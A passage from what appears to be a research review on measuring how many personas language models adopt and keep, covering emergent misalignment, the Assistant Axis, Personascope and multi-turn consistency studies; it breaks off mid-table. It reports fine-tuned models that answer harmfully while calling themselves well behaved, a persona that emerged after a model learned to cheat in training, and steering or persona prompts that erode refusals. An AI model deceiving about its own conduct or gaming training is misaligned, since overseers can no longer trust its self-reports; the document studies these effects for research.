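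These results don't prove that the fine-tuned models have fewer personas. Thirty yes-or-no answers allow for more than a billion different patterns, so a hundred personas could all give extreme ratings and still each have a different profile. $S$ and the share of extreme answers can't be used to tell these profiles apart because both treat each question separately. Comparing whole sets of 30 average ratings, for example by counting the directions in which they vary, would show whether the personas had merged into a few types or had only become more extreme in their ratings.

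A real difference on a questionnaire also does not guarantee a difference in behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), personas made models' self-descriptions more varied in half of the model-task combinations. But when the self-description and the task took place in separate conversations, adding personas did not restore the link between them in any model.

### Persona activations in Qwen3-235B

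Costa and Vicente also looked for a change inside the network. From activations recorded for 1,000 personas, they calculated the participation ratio at each layer of the three versions of Qwen3-235B. They first subtracted the average of all the personas from each one. If $G_{ij}$ is the inner product of the resulting activations for personas $i$ and $j$, the ratio is

$$\text{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i G_{ii}\big)^2}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}$$

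Personas that vary equally in two directions have a ratio of 2. If one direction carries seven eighths of the variance, the ratio falls to 1.28. Moving every persona by the same amount in the same direction leaves the ratio unchanged, because subtracting the average removes the shift. Scaling all the differences between personas by the same factor also leaves it unchanged. A fall in the ratio therefore means that the personas' arrangement has changed, and a uniform move towards "evil" could not have caused it.

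At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower than in the original for the version trained on insecure code and about 3.5% lower for the benign control, a difference of 7 percentage points. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two fine-tuned versions differed by only half a percentage point.

This only weakly supports a general collapse of personas. The network selects its next word in the final layers, so a difference concentrated there could mean that the model begins its replies in more similar ways while representing the personas much as before. The evidence also comes only from Qwen3-235B, the model that lost more coherence from the benign training.

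In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues mapped personality traits such as the Big Five, sycophancy and "evil" inside models, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The arrangement of these traits changed very little when the models were fine-tuned into misalignment. Directions extracted from an original assistant could still control the misbehaviour of its fine-tuned copies, which suggests the training had not scrambled them. The two results could both be right, since a map of traits may differ from a map of a thousand characters.

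Another weakness is that Costa and Vicente trained each model only once per condition. They estimated the uncertainty of the participation ratio by repeatedly drawing 80% of the personas, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of personas but not how much it would change in a second training run. This matters because emergent misalignment is sensitive to small details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the length of the replies in the training data explained most of an effect in which a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately. Four models and several datasets show the same pattern, so the polarization itself is unlikely to be an accident of one run, but a difference of 7 percentage points at one layer of one model could be.

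### Collapse or a darker Assistant

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning blurs the internal distinctions a model uses to tell characters apart and keep them consistent, which they call *persona-model collapse*. The main alternative, which follows from the persona selection model, is that the Assistant turns malicious or careless while the other characters stay intact. Costa and Vicente acknowledge that both could happen at once.

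There is good evidence that the Assistant does become darker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identifies a "toxic persona" feature in a model and shows that turning it up or down makes misalignment stronger or weaker. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment training in four open models strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened features tied to the Assistant's identity. Steering a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could bring misaligned models almost back to normal. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to transfer a misalignment persona direction to a model that shared only its pretraining with the source, which made just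 2.8% of that model's answers misaligned.

To test whether fine-tuning had turned the Assistant into a villain, Costa and Vicente had three of the original models answer the moral questionnaire as eight toxic characters, including a gang enforcer, a cult lieutenant and a vengeful prison guard. These characters scored low on care and fairness. The models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, kept high scores on both and mostly gave higher scores to the other themes as well. They take this as a sign that the Assistant had instead lost its moral distinctions. Qwen3.5 fit this pattern less well because its answers still distinguished between the themes.

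The comparison rules out an openly cruel Assistant but not a dishonest one, such as a con artist, who would also claim to care deeply about kindness and fairness. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found a similar case in Qwen 2.5 32B. They showed fine-tuned models descriptions of a well-behaved and a harmful AI system and asked which they resembled more. Models trained on bad medical advice, extreme sports or risky finance chose the harmful one at least 96% of the time. The model trained on insecure code always chose the well-behaved one, even though at least one of its ten replies was harmful on 65% of the test questions. Insecure code, the main training data in Costa and Vicente's study, therefore seems to produce a model whose description of itself is a poor guide to its behavior.

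The misbehaviour is also spread unevenly, which is hard to reconcile with a complete switch to an evil character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each test question lay from the harmful training data in the original model's activations. In four models trained on insecure code, answers to more distant questions were less evil, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the researchers instead told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. For Olmo 3.1, however, the two correlations were nearly the same, at −0.65 and −0.66.

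A darker Assistant would not by itself explain the polarized persona answers. If its traits spread equally to every character, all the averages would shift together and $S$ would stay the same, at least until the ratings reached the end of the scale. The characters' answers must also have become more extreme in both directions. The cause could be a loss of nuance inside the model, as Costa and Vicente believe, or a new habit of answering emphatically that left its understanding of the characters unchanged.

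Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment that could help distinguish these explanations. It would train a model on harmful data while also rewarding it for answering questionnaires in character as it did before, then test it on new personas and questions. If the Assistant still became harmful but the other characters kept their nuance, that would show that one change can happen without the other. Another test, which would take less compute, would be to strengthen the features that make a misaligned model behave well again and repeat the persona questionnaire. If the moderate answers came back, the model had probably never lost the ability to give them.

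## Classifying personas and mapping them inside the model

A classifier can label each reply as in character or not. This is a more direct test than questionnaire scores, which cannot show whether a model spoke as each character or only raised and lowered its ratings. Researchers can then use the in-character replies to study how the network distinguishes between characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu et al.) did both for three open assistants, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all well behind current models.

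### Labels for 275 roles

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up a list of 275 roles. These include engineers, accountants and a bard, as well as non-human characters that Persona Hub probably lacks, such as a wraith, a virus and the wind. Each model answered 240 questions under each of a role's five system prompts, giving 1,200 replies per role and 330,000 per model.

A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3. A refusal scored 0, and a reply that declined the role but still helped scored 1. A reply scored 2, for partial role-play, if the model presented itself as an AI with some of the role's attributes. Full role-play scored 3, for example when the model gave itself another name or never mentioned being an AI. Gemma once introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI designed to emulate a judge, which would score 2.

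This scale works better for a wraith than for an accountant, because a model playing an accountant can score 3 when it answers a tax question without mentioning AI, even if the Assistant would have written the same words.

To count adopted roles from the labels, an experimenter has to decide how many of the 1,200 replies must be in character. Suppose checkpoint A is fully in role in 95% of its replies for 200 roles and never for the other 75, while checkpoint B is fully in role in 10% of its replies for every role.

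| Counting rule | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 of 1,200 replies fully in role | 200 roles | 275 roles |
| At least half of the replies fully in role | 200 roles | 0 roles |
| Average share of replies fully in role | 69% | 10% |

Kumar and colleagues used the first rule when they repeated the procedure on the finished Olmo 3 Instruct model, and obtained usable data for all 275 roles. By that standard, Olmo 3 can adopt every role on the list. However, 50 replies are only about 4% of 1,200, and they could all come from one of the five system prompts. The rule works for collecting enough text to average, but it is too lenient for measuring persona range.

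Lu and colleagues' own pass rates are harder to turn into a count of personas because they averaged full and partial role-play separately, so 275 roles could yield up to 550 averages. Gemma produced 448, Qwen 463 and Llama 377. A missing average could mean the model rarely adopted the role, or that it did so so thoroughly that partial role-play was rare. Llama's low number may partly reflect the second case, since Llama often took on a human identity straight away.

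The judge's mistakes also affect the count. Let $a$ be the true share of replies in character, $t$ the share of those that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of all other replies that it accepts by mistake. The observed share $o$ is then

$$o = ta + f(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{o-f}{t-f}$$

If $t$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.10, an observed rate of 80% means a true rate of 82%, but an observed rate of 15% means a true rate of only 6%. With the 50-reply rule, a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of replies would pass all 275 roles for a model that never adopted any of them.

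Judges may not be accurate enough. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which character was speaking in dialogue from novels, scripts and videos. The best models were right about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Lu and colleagues' judge had an easier task because its prompt named the role, and newer models may do better. Another judge in their study agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples, but it was labelling replies as harmful or harmless, not distinguishing full from partial role-play. An experimenter comparing checkpoints would need hand-labelled samples from each one, because a judge may make more mistakes on a base model's rambling text than on an assistant's.

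### From replies to a map

The labels also determined which replies went into the map. Lu and colleagues averaged the network's activations over all the words in each reply. They then averaged these results across replies with the same role and label, so that each role became one or two points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which such points differ most. If $r_i$ is one of the $n$ averages and $\bar r$ is their mean, the first component is the direction $v$ of length one that maximizes

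$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The second component does the same among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. The table shows how many components are needed to account for 70% of the variance among the roles and among a separate set of 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic".

| Model | Components for roles | Components for traits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 4 | 4 |
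| Qwen 3 32B | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19 | 7 |

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on how to tell one model character from another, calls this space "remarkably low-dimensional". A space with few dimensions can still hold many personas. For example, four dimensions with ten distinguishable positions on each would have room for 10,000 characters. The 70% cut-off also leaves out nearly a third of the variance, which may include the differences between similar personas, such as an accountant and an auditor.

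Llama's 19 components are not evidence that it can play more characters than Gemma can, because the number of components falls when one direction dominates, even if the smaller differences between roles stay the same. The participation ratio, which Costa and Vicente computed for 1,000 personas, has the same limitation.

One direction dominates, and it is similar in all three models. Activations from different networks are not directly comparable, so Lu and colleagues compared how each model orders the roles along its first component. The correlations between models were above 0.92. In Gemma, professional roles such as engineer, reviewer and planner lie towards one end, and bohemian, hermit and wraith lie towards the other. The default Assistant, with no role in the prompt, is at the far professional end, so Lu and colleagues call this direction the Assistant Axis.

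Some of the axis's prominence may come from the method. The analysis mixes averages for full role-play with averages for partial role-play, where the model presents itself as an AI, so the data already contain a contrast between AI and character. This would not explain why an engineer and a bohemian end up so far apart. Repeating the analysis with full role-play alone would show how much of the axis remains.

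Kumar and colleagues' results partly check whether such directions match their names. They had Olmo 3 read 1,652 pieces of human advice and measured how far the activations pointed towards each of the 275 roles. Activations for practical advice pointed towards "mathematician" and "statistician", and those for constructive challenges towards "cynic" and "devil's advocate". The roles closest to comforting advice were less obvious, and included "hybrid" and "ecosystem". When a different judge sorted the same advice, the closest roles to comforting advice were "healer" and "mentor" instead.

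A narrower test gave weaker results. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, extracted directions for eight "reasoning personas", such as a planner and a verifier, which are closer to stages of problem-solving than to characters. For each paragraph of a model's reasoning, they ranked the eight by activation and compared the ranking with a judge's label of the text. A paragraph scores 1 if the labelled persona ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Average scores for the four models ranged from 0.35 to 0.54, compared with 0.34 expected from random ranking. Always putting the most common label first gave 0.49 to 0.59, and the activations beat this baseline in only two models.

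In one of the other two, the direction for exploring alternatives stayed active even though the text almost never explored any. The model may have been doing something it did not write down, or the direction may not be specific to exploring. Until experimenters can tell which explanation is right, they cannot use activations in place of labelled replies to count personas.

### Steering along the axis

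Adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes shows whether the direction affects its behaviour. Lu and colleagues did this with 50 roles near the Assistant's end of the axis, asking questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?". The further they steered away from the Assistant, the more often all three models took on another identity. For example, when Qwen was playing an economist and they asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

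When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen mostly invented human lives, Gemma more often took on non-human identities, and Llama split about evenly between the two. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to role-play and less likely to go along with harmful requests that relied on a persona.

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so Qwen's usual answer reflected the identity it defaulted to, not a limit on what it could write. The number of roles a model adopts can therefore rise substantially without any new training. But adopting more roles does not guarantee more distinct characters. With strong steering, Gemma and Llama shifted to a mystical, theatrical voice whatever the role. Lu and colleagues print five such replies from Llama, in which the researcher, planner, moderator and engineer all mention a tapestry. A judge that checked only whether the model still answered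 as the Assistant would count those four as successes, although a reader might well take them for a single character.

### What a base model reads and what it writes

Lu and colleagues used the base version of Gemma 2 27B to test whether the map exists before post-training, which would mean that post-training did not create the distinctions between roles. The base model's first three components were nearly the same as the assistant's, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. For each role, the base model's average and the assistant's had a similarity above 0.99.

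The second figure may be less impressive than it looks, because averages taken from one network usually share a large common part, whatever the role. If that part is ten times as long as the part specific to each role, two averages have a similarity of 0.99 even when their role-specific parts are unrelated. The figures for the components are better evidence because the analysis subtracts the common part first.

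More importantly, the base model only read the replies, which the assistant had written. The result shows that base Gemma represents the differences between a bard's text and an engineer's, but not that it would produce a bard if prompted for one, or keep the bard distinct from a wraith. A person can likewise tell a Scottish accent from a Texan one without being able to imitate either. The result also shows that post-training hardly changed how Gemma encodes this kind of text, so if post-training did reduce the number of characters Gemma can play, these activations would not necessarily reveal it.

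Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along the axis taken from the assistants while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" more often mentioned being friendly, kind or helpful. The axis therefore affects what base models write, and it seems to build on helpful human characters from the pretraining text. This experiment tested only one direction, so it doesn't provide evidence about the other characters on the list.

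The only way to show what the base model produces is to have it write as each persona and have a judge score the writing. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this for four traits at 17 points in Olmo 3's pretraining. Each checkpoint wrote 100 passages per trait, and the judge counted how many expressed it. Usable directions first appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. Evil levelled off soon afterwards, but humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

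Their results show that a model can represent a trait without being able to write it well. Some checkpoints that seldom expressed a trait still yielded directions that steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. The effect of steering also depends on format. One direction for evil raised the judge's score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 21.5 points in dialogue but by only 6.7 in narration.

### The default approach to advice

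In all of these experiments, researchers elicited the persona with a prompt or a steering direction. Kumar and colleagues instead applied a classifier to ordinary requests for advice to see which approach the models took on their own. They use "persona" to mean the stance of a single reply, which is narrower than a character with a voice and a history.

One study took 1,280 personal situations from Reddit, such as debts, infidelity and depression, and compared the top-rated human reply to each with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A judge scored every reply on two scales. One runs from challenging to comforting, and the other from taking away the person's agency or distorting reality to supporting a realistic decision.

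The two scores place a reply in one of five classes. Healers and Stoics both support a realistic decision, but Stoics challenge the person. An Enabler comforts without helping the person think, a Doomer is harsh without offering a way forward, and a Technician gives neutral, practical instructions. The Healer class also includes thoughtful replies with a neutral tone.

The table gives the share of Healer replies according to three judges, with the effective number of personas, out of 5, in brackets.

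| Replies from | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.2% (3.87) | 13.8% (4.65) | 14.5% (4.37) |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% (1.01) | 78.8% (2.10) | 92.0% (1.42) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% (1.24) | 63.4% (2.82) | 75.3% (2.34) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% (1.45) | 55.4% (3.10) | 65.4% (2.78) |

By all three judges' scores, the models comfort more and vary less than people do. The size of the difference depends heavily on the judge, so the first column is not enough to conclude that the models are almost completely uniform. GPT-5.4-nano matched one researcher's hand labels 73.1% of the time on comfort and only 46.8% on the second score, which separates Healers from Enablers and Stoics from Doomers.

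The human figure also pools top-rated replies from hundreds of people, in forums with very different habits, and any one of those people might comfort everybody. But a single adviser could reasonably vary its replies with the situation, and the contrast between humans and GPT-5.1 is clearer on that measure. GPT-5.4-nano classified between 26% and 93% of human replies as something other than Healer, depending on the kind of situation, but never more than 1.1% of GPT-5.1's replies.

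Kumar and colleagues say that these shares do not show what the models are capable of. Their test of Olmo 3 with and without labels for the right approach comes closer to measuring this. Without the labels, the model offered a constructive challenge in only 20.8% of the situations that called for one, even with 64 replies per situation instead of six, compared with 45.5% with them. Repeated sampling alone would therefore have made the model's range look much smaller than it is.

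### Training on human advice

Training on human replies restored the missing variety, as measured by the effective number of personas. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on human advice in three ways, and the number rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human replies themselves.

The added variety was mostly of the wrong kind, which an effective number does not measure because wise and cynical advisers count equally toward it. Where the human adviser had been a Stoic, the retrained models replied as a Doomer 57% to 68% of the time. Where the human had been a Healer, they replied as an Enabler 27% to 31% of the time, up from 12.5% before retraining. In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice preferred a retrained model's reply to the original's in only about a quarter of comparisons, whether they were judging immediate appeal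 or longer-term help.

A two-step method did better. The researchers had the model write its own replies, guided by human advice, and trained it on those closest to the human approach. They then used reinforcement learning to reward quality. The model's agreement with the approach each situation called for rose to 40.7%. Raters in a second study gave this model a 56.3% chance of beating the original on longer-term help, but they also saw slightly more potential for harm in its replies.

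The original model's activations contained more information about the right approach than its replies did. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on activations recorded before the model began its reply. The probe predicted whether a situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help. It was right 65.4% of the time, averaged over the three types, while the model's replies took the right approach 30.8% of the time. A model that always offered comfort would score 33.3%. The probe identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but the model offered a challenge in only 5% of them.

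As with Gemma's base model, this is evidence of what the network encodes, but it does not prove that the network uses the information. A probe given only the numbers that represent the words of the request, before the network had processed them, reached 59.9%, so much of what the first probe detected may have been the wording of the request.

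## How deeply and how long a persona is kept

Lu and colleagues labelled replies one at a time, which shows how often a model takes on a character, but not how much the character changes what the model will do or whether the model is still in character twenty questions later.

### Adoption depth and value drift

Personascope, a test suite by Berczi and colleagues, measures how deeply a persona affects a model's behavior. It tests each combination of model, persona and method of inducing the persona with 30 items. GPT-4.1 judges each reply against a rubric, and the suite uses the results to calculate two scores from 0 to 1.

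*Adoption depth* combines five measures: how often the model identifies itself as the persona, how rarely it says it is an AI, how rarely it admits to playing a part, whether the persona or the assistant dominates, and whether the persona holds up under pressure. One pressure item asks the model to step out of any character and say who it is "as the language model you actually are".

*Value drift* combines six measures. Five are about conduct, including how often the model refuses harmful requests, whether its refusals weaken over a nine-turn conversation, and how it answers two sets of moral questions. The sixth is whether the character claims knowledge it could not have, such as a fictional wizard claiming to understand modern programming.

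The value drift score measures only movement towards harm. Models that deeply adopted Marie Curie, the harmless control persona, scored close to zero. Models playing a miser or a pacifist probably would too, however much the role changed their answers. The score is therefore better suited to safety testing than to measuring persona range.

### Four versions of Voldemort

Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Lord Voldemort in four separate ways: 32 biographical examples in the prompt, fine-tuning to adopt the persona only when a special tag appears, fine-tuning without a tag, and a two-sentence system prompt.

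| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with a tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning without a tag | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort in nearly the same words, so a measure based only on introductions would rate them as equally successful. Their answers to value-laden questions ranged from the assistant's standard refusal to harmful advice in the character's voice.

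The system prompt's high scores surprised the researchers, so they tested other wordings. Three paraphrases gave similar results. A prompt containing only "You are Lord Voldemort" still reached a depth of 0.85, but value drift fell to 0.18. Most of the change in conduct therefore came from the instruction to answer in character. The bare prompt may be the fairer comparison with fine-tuning, which produced a value drift of 0.41 without a tag, more than twice as much.

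Another reason for scepticism, raised by a commenter on the post, is that earlier research found fine-tuning can hold up much better than prompting on adversarial questions. The commenter wondered whether larger models simply follow system prompts better. Personascope includes some pressure items but no sustained attempt to break the character, so it does not answer this objection.

Adopting a persona's name can change little else about a model, as two personas from outside the experiment show. Thor is a character that models at the UK AI Security Institute took on spontaneously after learning to cheat in training. The model called itself Thor in all eight samples, but its depth was only 0.51 and it refused all 40 harmful requests. Spiral, a mystical voice that users have drawn out of GPT-4o, reached a depth of 0.81 and also refused all 40. Because each persona was tested on only 40 requests,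 its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 7%.

No configuration combined low depth with high drift. Berczi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model's conduct does not change unless it adopts the identity. But they tested only models that someone had tried to give a persona. The model fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers while describing itself as well behaved, so it would probably be a counterexample.

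### Unable or disinclined

With the Voldemort system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reached a depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35. Claude seldom refused the identity questions outright, but it mostly answered them as itself. It identified as Voldemort at a rate of 0.43, compared with 0.95 for GPT-4.1. It adopted all four personas in the study only shallowly, including Curie, so an aversion to villains cannot be the whole explanation. Berczi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's character and safety training suppresses other personas.

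At least three kinds of model could have a depth of 0.35: one that cannot write a convincing Voldemort, one that can but whose training favours answering as the Assistant, and one that plays the part well but drops it when someone sincerely asks what they are talking to. The third would lose points on several items for behaviour that many developers want. The system prompt also includes an instruction to answer "all subsequent questions" in character, so a model that stays Voldemort when asked to step out may only be giving priority to the earlier instruction.

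Older results from a different benchmark help separate ability from willingness. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) gave ten models 200 personas and 10,000 questions, and two judge models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on five tasks.

| Task | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the action the persona would take | 4.28 | 4.37 | 4.20 |
| Justifying an action the persona took | 2.47 | 4.52 | 4.51 |
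| Speaking as the persona would | 3.04 | 3.98 | 4.10 |
| Answering questions about itself in character | 3.47 | 4.81 | 4.67 |
| Avoiding toxic replies | 4.94 | 4.88 | 4.96 |
| Average | 3.64 | 4.51 | 4.49 |

Claude 3 Haiku refused 2.6 times as often as the other nine models combined, typically on the grounds that it was an AI without personal experience. But it chose the persona's likely action about as well as the others, so it could evidently predict what these people would do, even when it refused to speak as someone with a past. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same developer, did not show this pattern.

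This pattern is not visible in the average. The average also includes a task on which a model can score well by refusing, since a model that declines to answer cannot be toxic. Without that task, Haiku's average would be 3.32.

When a model refuses to adopt a persona, an experimenter can test whether it is able to by changing the request. For example, asking for a scene in which Voldemort answers the same questions would show whether the model can write him without claiming to be him. Brief retraining is a stronger test. In Dierking and colleagues' experiment, it restored a viewpoint that the model had seemed to lose. If neither method works, the model probably can't produce the persona.

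### Question wording and sample size

Several early findings from Personascope disappeared when Berczi and colleagues replaced leading questions with open ones.

| Measure | Leading question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| "Subordinate aide" answers when the tag-triggered model steps out of character | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Voldemort's in-character rationalizations | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Tag-triggered models' admissions that they are playing a role | 0.95 | 0.45 |

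Leading questions can make a persona look either deeper or shallower. Admitting to a role lowers adoption depth, so for that item the persona looks deeper with the open question than with the leading one. If the five components of depth have equal weight, switching to the open question would raise the total by 0.10. The published scores all use the open questions, but another team's open questions might give different scores.

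The samples are also small. Most configurations had eight per item, so a model that stayed in character all eight times could have a true rate as low as about 69%. The four versions of Voldemort had 32 samples, which raises that lower limit to 91%. The error margins do not include variation between fine-tuning runs.

GPT-4.1 was both the main judge and one of the models tested. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rescored the four versions of Voldemort, adoption depth changed by no more than 0.01, and value drift for the system prompt version fell from 0.64 to 0.58. This is reassuring, but it covers only one character. The main experiment had only four characters, three of them villains or tyrants, so the results provide little evidence about more ordinary ones.

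### Consistency over sixty lines

PersonaGym and most of Personascope use short exchanges. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead had small open models play a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner in conversations of 10 to 60 lines with another model. They defined three measures of consistency, in which a judge model decides whether two texts agree ($J=1$) or not ($J=0$).

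*Prompt-to-line consistency* compares each line $r_t$ with the persona description $P$. *Line-to-line consistency* compares it with every earlier line and gives no credit if it contradicts any of them:

$$C_{\text{prompt}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)\qquad C_{\text{line}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t}J(r_i,r_t)$$

For the third measure, *question-and-answer consistency*, the judge uses the conversation so far to answer questions about the character, then compares its answers with those the description implies.

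In longer conversations, two of the models became less faithful to their descriptions while their line-to-line consistency rose. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that lines which depart from the persona tend to agree with one another. Under the line-to-line formula, this explanation holds only if the persona is missing from the start. Suppose a model playing a depressed patient is cheerful in all ten lines. Its prompt-to-line consistency is 0 and its line-to-line consistency is 1. If it is depressed for four lines and then cheerful for six, each cheerful line contradicts an earlier one, and line-to-line consistency falls to 0.33. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift as the embedding distance between a character's later answers and its first ones, so a persona that the model never adopted can also have a drift of zero.

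The table gives prompt-to-line consistency for Llama 3.1 8B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded this measure.

| Role | Training | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines | 60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Before | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Patient | After | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Student | Before | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Student | After | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
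| Chat partner | Before | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Chat partner | After | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Only the patient clearly drifted before training. The figures are averages over whole conversations, so they understate how much consistency fell late in a conversation. If the 60-line conversations were as consistent over their first 40 lines as the 40-line ones, the patient's consistency in the last 20 lines would be about 0.44.

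Larger models had the same problem. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B scored at least 0.97 as chat partners but 0.64 and 0.46 as patients, probably because simulated patients tend to recover after a few kind words. Abdulhai and colleagues link this tendency to the cheerful manner that RLHF encourages, but they did not test a base model, so the link remains a guess.

In their own training runs, post-training could raise or lower retention. Averaged over lengths, the patient's score rose from 0.66 to 0.90 with reinforcement learning, but fell to 0.56 with supervised fine-tuning and to 0.34 with KTO, a method that learns from replies labelled desirable or undesirable. The reinforcement learning reward was the same measure as the test, so some of the improvement may be specific to the judge.

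The judge agreed with people on 88% of the patient ratings, but some of its decisions are odd. In one published conversation, it marked a man with severe imposter syndrome as out of character for constantly fearing failure. A character can also score high on consistency because it is bland and so has fewer chances to contradict its description. Mistral 7B was generally more faithful to its descriptions than Llama 3.1 8B, but its dialogue was less varied.

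### Fading over a hundred rounds

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes one proposed cause, which is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the network's attention as the conversation grows.

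In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models playing eight fictional characters over more than 100 rounds of conversation. They cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut. The questions never became part of the conversation, so they could not remind the model of its role.

Fidelity to the persona depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. When the user interviewed the character about its life, fidelity was significantly lower only in the final rounds, but when the user asked for everyday help such as recipes or travel plans, it was lower by round 7 and never recovered. The default Assistant shows roughly the opposite pattern, drifting most in conversations about therapy and philosophy and hardly at all in coding.

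The characters became more like the assistant but stayed coherent. Their personality scores moved towards those of the same model without a persona, and they used fewer of their typical words and more of the assistant's. By the end, an algorithm found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the characters from the assistant. The characters also refused harmful requests more often, closer to the assistant's rate. Larger models lost less fidelity, but even the largest lost some. The conversations stayed well within the length that each model can process, so the persona description was still part of the model's input.

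A model can also remember a role and still stop playing it. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven recent models a standing instruction and tested them on it after 3 to 12 turns. They ran two copies of each conversation, one asking the model to restate the instruction and the other giving it a new task. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the instruction during the task, it could still state the instruction in the other copy. This figure covers numerical, formatting and other rules as well as personas.

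Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring the share of personas that models keep. Averaged over the tested turns, models followed role and persona instructions 89.7% of the time. For all instructions together, the rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, a difference of fewer than two replies out of 175. Twelve turns may be too few to show a decline, or current models may be steadier than older ones. Models also differed widely, from 62.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash.

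Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, found that personas faded very little. They had six models continue 40 stories from midway through and interviewed the characters at five checkpoints. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median drift was zero. The persona was part of the situation throughout, as in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' interviews.

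The results for the characters' choices were less impressive. At each of 3,846 decisions, Zhang and colleagues removed the persona, kept the facts of the situation, and had the model choose again. In three out of four cases, the model without the persona made a choice the persona would accept. The persona changed how forcefully the character acted in fewer than one case in five. A cautious character can therefore seem perfectly retained when the model is cautious by default. The comparison sorts actions into five levels of force, from yielding to crossing a line, so it misses a change from one action to another at the same level.

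Steady behaviour can also be misleading when it is only repetition. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had models trade a stock over 102 days as an overconfident, loss-averse or herd-following investor. The personas changed the trades, but some of the apparent stability came from a model repeating one action regardless of the news. A model that played the overconfident investor by buying every day would be easy to distinguish and never out of character, but it would show only one habit of that persona.

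### Counting the personas that last

Most of these studies report average scores, which don't show how many personas the model kept. An average fidelity of 4 out of 5 could mean that every persona fell to 4, or that three quarters stayed at 5 and the rest fell to 1. Per-line consistency doesn't show how many were kept either. A model that stays in persona in 99% of its lines has only a 55% chance of getting through 60 lines without a slip, if the slips are independent.

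A *retention curve* gives the share of adopted personas that a checkpoint still holds after each number of turns. If a checkpoint adopts $A$ personas in its first replies and $S(t)$ is the share it still holds $t$ turns later, the count becomes

$$N(t)=A\times S(t)$$

Suppose an experimenter tries 200 personas on each of two checkpoints. The first adopts 180 and then loses 3% of those it still keeps at every turn, while the second adopts 150 and loses 0.5% per turn.

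| Turns after the first reply | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 150 |
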